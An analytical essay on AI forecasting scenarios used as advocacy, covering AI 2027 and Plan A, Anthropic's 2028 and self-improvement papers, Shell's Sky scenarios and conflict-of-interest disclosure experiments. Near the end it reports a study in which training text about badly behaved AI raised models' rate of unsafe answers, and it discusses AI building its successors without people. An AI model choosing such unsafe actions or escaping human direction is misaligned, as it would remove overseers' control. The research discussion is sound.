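The team says that it recommends adopting Plan A and predicts the effects that would follow. Filan compared this with the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which forecast what governments would do but engaged in some "wishcasting" about alignment. He suggested that the new scenario does the reverse, wishcasting about governments and forecasting alignment. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it. The team had failed to write a believable ending with enough time for alignment until it could assume that the American government would follow its advice, instead of having to predict what the government would do.

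But authors who assume that a plan is adopted must keep assuming it for as long as the plan runs. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when that suits them. The United States therefore has to keep making good decisions for more than a decade, through several elections. Alexander called the middle of the story a "pleasant fantasy". The team explains the political will by having trustworthy AI advisers persuade voters and politicians to choose better policies, which Alexander described as an "excuse". The plan thus depends on a prediction about how people will respond to AI.

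The story's happy ending is also less likely than the word "prediction" suggests. Lifland thinks an attempt at Plan A has a 42% chance of leading to a great future, so readers who take everything after 2029 as what the authors expect to follow from the deal will be too optimistic.

The team also chose the starting date. It assumed that companies would otherwise automate AI research in 2030, the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo's median, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is the end of 2028. If he is right, the deal in the story comes too late. The team had a good reason to choose 2030, since it wanted its scenarios to cover different dates, but the later date also gave its plan time to work.

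Most of these predictions may never be testable. People can compare *AI 2027* with events as they happen, but they can test predictions about Plan A's effects only if governments adopt it, which the authors give at most a 20% chance.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote its plan as a story partly to test it with scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says a proposal passes if its author can write a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. If a government in the story could gain by cheating on a treaty but doesn't, the writer has to explain why.

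One example is the goal of beating China to AGI. If the United States won by a year, it could use that year to sabotage Chinese AI, offer China a licence, or do nothing while China catches up. Someone who can't say which they would choose doesn't yet have a strategy. The team makes a similar point about legal liability for AI companies. Liability might prevent some reckless products, but the threat of a later lawsuit may not deter a company that fears losing to a Chinese rival within two months.

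The exercise also changed Plan A. The team wanted the two countries to agree a pause before AI could outperform human programmers, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. The team now considers such a programme more urgent in the real world too, which is the best evidence that writing the story helped.

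The team says passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, just as a client should demand a blueprint and a cost estimate from a builder, though these don't guarantee that the builder deserves the contract. It also lists several drawbacks of scenarios. Readers can't tell which details the writers are sure about or which ones the plan depends on, so they may argue about trivia. A busy official may not have time for a long story. Writers can become more confident without noticing the parts they have glossed over, and they can grow too attached to one future. The team also cites the psychological finding that people rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine.

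One of the team's own examples shows that last danger. The team calls retraining a bad proposal because AI that can do all office work could soon do the jobs that people retrain for. The argument is persuasive in that future, but the invented retraining course tested earlier against the British scenarios failed in three futures and was good value in the other two. Writing out a single future can't reveal this, so scenario scrutiny complements a scenario set rather than replacing it. The team accepts that policies should also work in other plausible worlds.

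Another weakness is that whoever writes a plan also decides what its opponents do. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader objected that American politicians might simply take over the AI companies by 2028. The story leaves out this possibility, even though AI dominates the election in it. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games, in which someone has the job of making the plan fail. A war game can expose a flaw, but the planners still have to take the result seriously. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in a war game before the Battle of Midway, a Japanese officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. His superiors dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming, and the real American fleet then carried out a similar ambush.

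The team also examined its own plan much more thoroughly than the others. In a discussion of the launch post by the AI Futures Project, one author acknowledged that the short scenarios for the alternatives had less detail and no definite outcome. Another reply called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". But Hamamoto's summary of Lifland's comparison gives an estimated outcome for every option except Plan S, so the figures support the claim that Plan A is better than racing but don't show that it is better than stopping.

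### Does it help to keep the two claims apart?

Publishing forecasts and recommendations in separate documents makes it easier for readers to accept one without the other. Someone can believe that AI companies will soon automate their own research and still think a deal with China is naive, while another reader might doubt the dates but want the deal as insurance. If a single document mixed forecasts with advice, readers could easily wonder whether the writers expected an event or were trying to bring it about. The separation also means that the writers can't explain away a failed prediction in *AI 2027* as only an aspiration.

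However, the case for adopting the plan soon depends on the forecast. The introduction to Plan A starts with the disaster that *AI 2027* predicted, and the proposed deal would look premature if automated research were twenty years away. The same small group chose the date, described what would happen without a deal, wrote the deal and estimated how much safer it would make the world. Even an honest forecaster can make a series of small judgements that all favour the policy they already prefer, and publishing the forecast and the plan as separate documents doesn't remove that bias.

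*AI 2027* had aims beyond forecasting. Lifland said on AXRP that scenarios are a good way to reach a wide audience because they make a danger feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. The authors also hoped to start a conversation about steering towards better futures. They could have these aims and still try to predict accurately, but a reader has reason to ask whether they would have worked as hard to publicise a reassuring forecast.

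Some evidence suggests that the team doesn't simply fit its forecasts to its policy. In 2025 it moved its predicted dates later, when earlier ones would have been more useful for campaigning. Plan A's default date of 2030 is also later than Kokotajlo's own estimate. But doing both jobs has interfered with the forecasting at least once. The AI Futures Project (2026) said that it published its second-quarter forecast update late partly because of the rush to finish Plan A. That update moved the predicted dates slightly earlier.

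A group could reduce the conflict by using a forecast from people who aren't promoting a plan. In 2025, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. An advocate could show that a policy is worthwhile even at those odds. The AI Futures Project would lose something by doing this, because its reputation for forecasting is a major reason people read its advice.

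### Can a warning feed the race it describes?

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, the team denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the scenario could still have that effect. In the story, China steals an American model and has its leading AI companies work together, while American leaders fear losing their lead if they pause. An official in Washington who finds this convincing might decide to move faster. Officials in Beijing could see that as proof of American intentions and speed up too.

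Kokotajlo described a criticism of this kind on Lawfare, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks the group's work inadvertently reinforces a harmful narrative about a race with China. Ngo would prefer to reject the idea of a race, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo replied that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, so the team started from their view and tried to show them a way out. He added that Ngo might be right.

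The reply explains why the team chose this framing but doesn't address whether it does harm. The competition began before *AI 2027*, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A single scenario probably added little to it. To show that it added anything, critics would need evidence, such as an official citing the scenario as a reason to speed up. Vance's concern that China would keep developing AI during an American pause fits Ngo's argument, but Vance could have had it without reading *AI 2027*.

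Plan A may have reinforced the narrative in another way. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the United States and China reach a deal, which could encourage politicians to think that domestic regulation has to wait for one. Publishing the scenario exposed this weakness, which had not come up during the year of writing, and Kokotajlo now has possible regrets about it. He thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also argues Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. The team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation that August.

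### How news outlets labelled the two documents

News outlets mostly recognized that *AI 2027* was a prediction and Plan A a recommendation. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* called *AI 2027* a "gloomy prediction" and said that in Plan A the group was "advocating" cooperation. The Croatian site tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* described Plan A as a plan to save humanity. Qubit's Hungarian article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) called *AI 2027* a forecast and Plan A a set of proposals. But it also reported that the group meant such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecy, which describes Plan A much better than *AI 2027*.

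The German site F-News came closest to ignoring the disclaimer. It told readers that Plan A describes what should happen, not what probably will, but still judged "AI 2040" unconvincing as a forecast because too many conditions had to be met at once. This criticism is partly fair, since the authors do predict the effects of the deal. But it doesn't work as an objection to the deal itself, which they also consider unlikely.

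The team does not label Plan A entirely consistently. On the web page, it states that Plan A is primarily a recommendation, but in the text supplied for search results and link previews, it describes Plan A as "a detailed forecast and recommendation". That description is accurate, because the document contains both, but it is less clear than the statement on the page, and many people will see only the preview.

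Coverage also treated the two documents as one story. 80,000 Hours titled its podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, as if Plan A were a sequel. Semafor's columnist wrote that AI safety advocates had used fear as a motivator, cited *AI 2027* as a clear example, and wondered whether the more optimistic Plan A might be a better sales pitch. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. But tportal reports that he also hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate when an American president panics about AI. If he hopes for that, he is trying to persuade people, even if the analysis is careful.

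### How a reader could check an advocate

Readers can check whether an advocate makes mistakes and bias easier to find, even though they can't observe the advocate's motives. An advocate can help by stating the odds of the danger and the odds that the proposed remedy will succeed. The AI Futures Project does this unusually well. It publishes a 3–15% chance that anyone will adopt its plan and admits that the plan could easily end in catastrophe, which few campaigners would do. The main gap is Plan S, which needs the same estimates as the other plans. The odds would also be more useful beside the story than in a supplement.

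Dated revisions show whether an advocate changes their mind when the evidence changes. The group publishes a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts and dated its explanatory note on *AI 2027*. It also keeps a log of changes to Plan A, and Hamamoto found that the log ran into late September 2026. Readers need that log because published accounts of the plan give different figures. In Alexander's launch post, the citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033, while in Hamamoto's October account it starts at $45,000 in 2032. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say which version it comes from.

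Advocates should also name their funders, because a donor can influence a debate without changing any numbers, by choosing to support forecasters who already expect disaster. According to Hamamoto, the group says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, and from one major individual donor, whom Hamamoto doesn't name. On this account, the group only partly follows the practice, since readers can't check an anonymous donor's interests.

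Finally, an advocate can invite rival scenarios. The group did this for *AI 2027*, but the results disappointed Lifland. Kokotajlo has since welcomed "Europe 2031", a scenario by other authors he partly disagrees with, and said he would love to see more. The group sketched Plan A's competitors itself, which is better than leaving them out but lets the group decide how well they perform. Some of the plan's critics want a much harder stop to AI research. If one of them wrote out Plan S at the same length, with odds and an opponent who tries to break it, readers could compare the two plans on equal terms.

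## What changes when the publisher builds the technology?

An outside group such as the AI Futures Project can recommend a slowdown but doesn't build AI models itself. A company that does build them differs in three ways. It knows things that outsiders don't, such as how well its unreleased models work. It gains or loses money depending on what readers conclude. It can also help bring about the future it describes through its decisions about what to build and when to release it.

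A company's inside knowledge is a reason to take its scenario more seriously, though its financial stake is a reason for doubt. The company can also act on the scenario, which complicates both judgments. When it writes that it will automate its own research by 2028, it may be announcing a plan rather than guessing, as an outsider would be.

### Two futures for 2028

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two ways that competition with China could stand in 2028.

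In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI supports the world economy, Chinese AI firms sell to only a few autocracies, and the United States can press Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its slightly weaker AI to use faster, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Its military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap AI across poorer countries.

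American policy decides which future arrives.

| Policy area | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The US closes loopholes and pays for enforcement against smuggling | Loopholes stay open and the US relaxes some controls |
| Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers | The US disrupts it | Chinese companies carry on |
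| Exports of American AI | The government promotes them and sales soar | Chinese systems win customers on price |

Anthropic calls its two futures "hypothetical future scenarios" and gives neither a probability, but it states as the company's own view which one is desirable. Its recommendations begin "To ensure we land in scenario one".

A pair of scenarios like this can support a policy without predicting that anyone will adopt it. Two possible policies and two possible results make four combinations, and Anthropic wrote up two.

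| | US far ahead in 2028 | China close behind in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| US tightens controls | First scenario | No scenario |
| US doesn't tighten controls | No scenario | Second scenario |

Someone who reads only the two scenarios will think that export controls always work and that nothing else does. If the real chance of a large American lead were 60% with tighter controls and 40% without them, the controls would add 20 percentage points, which a legislator could weigh against their drawbacks. A reader of the two scenarios would infer a difference closer to 100 points. Officials also can't use the scenarios to stress-test export controls, because the controls' success is a premise of the first one.

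The introduction also draws a sharper contrast than the scenarios do. It describes Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the full second scenario they are still a few months behind. Anthropic estimates that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, so the gap in model quality in its bad scenario is much like the present one. That scenario differs more from the present in how widely China uses and sells its AI.

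Anthropic has a good defense. The first line of the announcement says that the paper "explains our views", and the company's *Policy* page lists it among its proposals. This is more candid than disclaiming any view and then letting the choice of scenarios imply one. The paper also argues for the link between chips and leadership, citing, for example, an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. And a company can be right about a policy that benefits it. Anthropic has also supported laws that require developers, including itself, to disclose more about the risks of their models.

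But readers can't learn from the phrase "our views" how Anthropic would benefit from the policies it supports. Restrictions on distillation would protect its models from imitators, chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would help it find customers abroad. The paper defends all three as serving democracy and national security. That defense may be sincere and correct, but even readers who agree with it should know that the policies would also make the company richer.

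### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged seven of the paper's assumptions. One was that only two futures are possible. Ding argued that China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet reached China, Russia and Iran without making them democracies. He also doubted that AI will divide neatly into American and Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American start-up, already lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

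Ding's best evidence is about how fast technologies spread. Anthropic's paper says that a government could deploy a new military AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a two-year lead in 2028 matters less, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls, such as encouraging China to build its own chip industry, matter more.

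Ding is less convincing about dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028. But the paper says Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. One reader commented on the newsletter that Ding hardly considered the possibility of massive improvement within a short time. If AI speeds up its own development, the history of electricity may be a poor guide.

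Anthropic and Ding also disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing, and that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. Ding isn't convinced that a large lead produces safer AI, and he expects tighter chip controls to damage cooperation. Plan A gives some support to Anthropic's argument about talks, since China accepts the deal when it is losing. But that deal gives China a tie, while Anthropic's first scenario offers it permanent second place.

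In ChinAI, Ding raised a problem that has little to do with China. He wrote that officials who don't know the field may simply trust Anthropic's technical judgement, and that many people who could correct them now work for the company or hope to. A very valuable company can hire its critics, even if it only wants their expertise, which a think tank usually can't do. Two weeks after the paper came out, Ding was surprised by how little debate it had caused. He added that with unlimited time he would sketch several likelier alternatives to the two scenarios.

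### What only the company can see

Three weeks later, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which relied much more on inside knowledge. It asks how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. It describes three scenarios and, unlike the May paper, says in words how likely some of them are.

- Progress stalls, and the world slowly absorbs the AI it already has. The authors include this "for completeness" but don't think it likely.
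- AI does most of the work of AI research while people choose the direction and judge the results. The authors think the world is probably heading here.
- AI builds its successors without people. The authors call this plausible if current trends continue, and say they have no good intuitions about what such a world would look like.

The evidence includes figures that no outsider could have collected. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

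Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, and some depend on the company's own product. For example, another copy of Claude judged whether each programming session had succeeded. In a different test, researchers asked AI models for a better next step at 129 moments when a member of staff had taken a research project in an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. A footnote reports the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A reader who remembers only the 64% could think Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

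Anthropic is open about much of this. It warns that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, that staff probably overestimated their own output, and that the 129 moments were not a fair comparison of people and AI. It also prints vivid remarks by unnamed employees, including one who said they hadn't written any code for about five months, and notes that these are not official company positions. The remarks make the scenarios more believable, and the disclaimer lets the company avoid responsibility for what the employees said.

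The financial stake is harder to interpret than in the May paper. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public when it issued this warning. A claim that alarms regulators can also attract investors, who may well want shares in a company whose product is about to automate AI research. The scenario Anthropic considers unlikely, in which progress stalls, is probably also the worst for its share price. Anthropic's inside knowledge and financial interest both favor the same conclusion, and readers can't tell how much each contributed.

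Fortune also reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, but Favaro and Clark's position was more conditional. They thought it would be good for the world to have the *option* of a pause, and expected that Anthropic would slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That expectation is partly a forecast about Anthropic and partly a promise by it, and the company can keep the condition from being met by setting a high standard for verification. The condition has a serious rationale, because a company that stopped alone would mainly give the lead to a rival.

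In September 2026, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Evaluators with enough access could check figures like the 76%, so readers could use a developer's inside knowledge without having to trust its motives. The call for a slower pace does not directly reverse the May paper, since a country with a two-year lead could use some of that time for safety. But politicians could still quote the two texts to support opposite positions on how fast to develop AI.

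OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This warning gives critics less to test than a worked-out scenario would.

### Shell's Sky

Oil companies published scenarios about their own industry long before AI companies did. Shell used scenarios in internal planning led by Pierre Wack, and it has also released many sets to the public, including one in 2025 about AI and energy. The most disputed is Sky, which Shell published in March 2018 to show how the world could meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

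In Sky, Shell's scenario for meeting the Paris goal, oil demand peaks in 2025, gas demand peaks in the 2030s, and the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2070. Shell told readers in its *Definitions and Cautionary note* that its scenarios were not predictions and that investors should not rely on them when trading its shares. It also said that it had no immediate plans to move to a net-zero business over the next 10 to 20 years.

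In a later notice, Shell says more bluntly that its scenarios "are not Shell's strategy or business plan". It describes the assumptions behind a newer version, Sky 2050, as technically possible but "not necessarily plausible", although people usually expect a scenario to be at least plausible. Shell also says in the notice that its scenarios are not forecasts, but a few sentences later it says that another scenario, Archipelagos, uses data to work out "what we believe will occur in the future", which is a forecast.

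Unlike a ministry, a listed company can be sued by shareholders who lose money. The notice refers to an American law on securities litigation and lists more than a dozen risks. Anthropic will have similar reasons for caution once it sells shares to the public, so its future scenarios may come with longer disclaimers from which readers learn less about its views.

In *Shell Game*, Greg Muttitt (2018) of Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, argued that Sky served Shell's interests. He pointed out that in the scenario, oil use in 2050 is still 88% of its 2018 level and gas use is 93%. Investors had wanted to know how Shell would cope if governments acted on climate change, but in this future, he wrote, the company "faces no stress". Sky also assumes that the energy system can't change dramatically before about 2030. Shell needed 11.5 years to sell its proven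 reserves, almost exactly the length of that slow period.

Shell's head of scenarios, Jeremy Bentham, replied to critics that Sky was a very challenging outlook for the company because oil and gas would peak within the period it was already planning investments for. Evans (2018) tested the critics' charge in *In-depth*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, by comparing Sky with 18 academic scenarios that limit warming to similar levels. Sky's oil demand ranked tenth out of the 19, close to the average. But its total energy demand was at the top of the range, and its emissions fell more slowly than in most of the others. It also had far more solar power than any of them. The comparison partly supports the critics, though less than the oil and gas figures alone would suggest.

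Which scenarios a company publishes may matter more than the details in them. In 2015, Bentham said that Shell had developed scenarios for internal use that respected the 2°C limit, but that publishing them might not be "helpful". The two scenarios it had published in 2013 both went far beyond that limit, so readers comparing them could not learn how Shell imagined staying within it. The archives described in *Ghost in a Shell* have a similar gap, as the scenarios barely mention the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s.

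Outside checks helped readers to judge Shell's Sky scenario. Shell paid researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess it, and they found a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C if the world also ended deforestation and cut other greenhouse gases. Imperial College London's *Fossil fuel companies’ projections won’t meet Paris Agreement climate goals* describes a later independent study that put Sky's peak at 1.81°C. The results are close, so Shell's funding doesn't seem to have distorted the calculation much. The dispute was about what counts as meeting the Paris Agreement's goals. The independent researchers judged that most of the scenarios they examined did not meet them, and one warned against letting oil companies "mark their own work".

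According to Carbon Brief, Shell's 2021 version of the scenario limited warming in 2100 to 1.5°C but had exactly the same long-term fossil fuel use as the original. It made up the difference by assuming that many more trees would be planted.

### Does it help to admit a conflict of interest?

A developer could disclose its financial interest beside its scenario, for example by writing "We will earn more if governments adopt these policies". Experiments on financial and medical advice suggest that this disclosure would help less than one might expect and could even make the advice worse.

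*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, in which people estimated how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance. Their advisers could examine it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimate was high. Half of the estimators whose advisers wanted a high figure learned about this conflict of interest.

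| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious. Their estimates averaged $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, and the estimators took off only $2.67 more, so the average estimate rose by $1.33. This benefited the advisers, even though the disclosure was meant to protect the estimators.

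Cain and colleagues gave two explanations. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have issued a warning, and they may exaggerate deliberately because they expect people to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments that found evidence of both. A developer could behave in the same way. If it expected officials to treat its two-year lead as one year, it might write three years instead. This is a possibility to watch for, but there is no evidence that Anthropic has done it.

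Later experiments have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, clients could punish bad advice, or advisers had a strong professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that many of these experiments made dishonesty unusually easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so anyone who later saw that range could tell whether they had lied. In medicine, the right answer is often unclear, and biased doctors may sincerely believe their own advice.

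AI scenarios are closer to medicine in this respect. Nobody can show in 2026 that a developer lied about 2028, and its staff may believe what it publishes. A developer has a reputation to lose, but governments may act on a scenario before events have tested it. Competition might provide a quicker check. Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Rival AI companies could similarly correct one another's scenarios, but they are less likely to correct a claim that benefits all of them, such as the claim that governments should promote American AI abroad.

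Disclosing a conflict of interest also has a downside when the advice is good. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave sound advice but had to reveal a conflict. Disclosure damaged their relationship with the client, an effect Sah and Feiler call a "disclosure penalty." If Anthropic is right that AI is close to automating its own research, a prominent notice about its share sale could lead officials to ignore an accurate warning.

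A statement of interests doesn't reveal what a company has left out, either. In laboratory games by Jin (2015), people with private information tended to share what was favourable and withhold what wasn't. The recipients were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Shell's unpublished 2°C scenarios are an example from outside the laboratory. It would help readers of a developer's scenario to know which futures the company worked out but decided not to publish, as well as who profits from the ones it published.

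### How a developer's scenario could come true

Unlike *AI 2027*, Anthropic's *2028* is openly meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The company hopes readers will act to bring about the first scenario and prevent the second. This isn't dishonest, since every campaigner describes the future in the hope of changing it. But a developer's scenario can also come true in ways that don't depend on persuading a government.

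A developer that publishes a scenario can help make it come true by attracting investors. Suppose the developer needs $60 billion of computing power to build the system in its scenario and can raise $20 billion a year, which means it will take three years. If the scenario convinces investors that the system is near and they supply $30 billion a year instead, it will take two. The developer's early date would then prove accurate partly because investors believed it. An independent forecaster could publish the same date and have the same effect on investors, but would not receive the money.

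Rivals may react too. Anthropic expects a close race to put pressure on companies to release models early, and that pressure depends on how large they believe the gap is, whatever its real size. For example, a laboratory might test a new model for six months if it thought its nearest rival was a year behind, but for only two months if it thought the rival was close. A scenario that exaggerated the rival's progress would then shorten testing by four months. The rival may respond to the early release by cutting its own tests, which would put both companies in the race that the scenario described.

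Publishing a scenario can also make it less likely to come true. In Anthropic's first scenario, a large lead would give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing. Chinese officials who read this have another reason to spend money on domestic chips, which would make the lead harder to keep. Anthropic answers that such spending has achieved little so far because China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. That may remain true until 2028, but the longer the competition lasts, the more it matters whether Ding is right that controls speed up China's efforts.

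Scenarios might also influence AI directly, because developers train their models on text that includes stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a small language model on different text about AI, then gave each one thousands of questions with a safe and an unsafe answer. Some of the questions drew on *AI 2027*. The ordinary version chose the unsafe answer 45% of the time. Adding artificial documents about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, but on questions about topics that the documents didn't cover, the rate stayed at 40%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting the two rates to 9% and 6%. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the version trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one, and the version trained on good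 examples remained the safest. The models were far weaker than current systems, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is not the same as acting. The experiment also added about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, far more than any single scenario contains. It therefore doesn't show that a published warning has made any AI dangerous, but it does suggest that a developer worried about frightening stories could add better examples to its training data, which no other publisher of scenarios can do.
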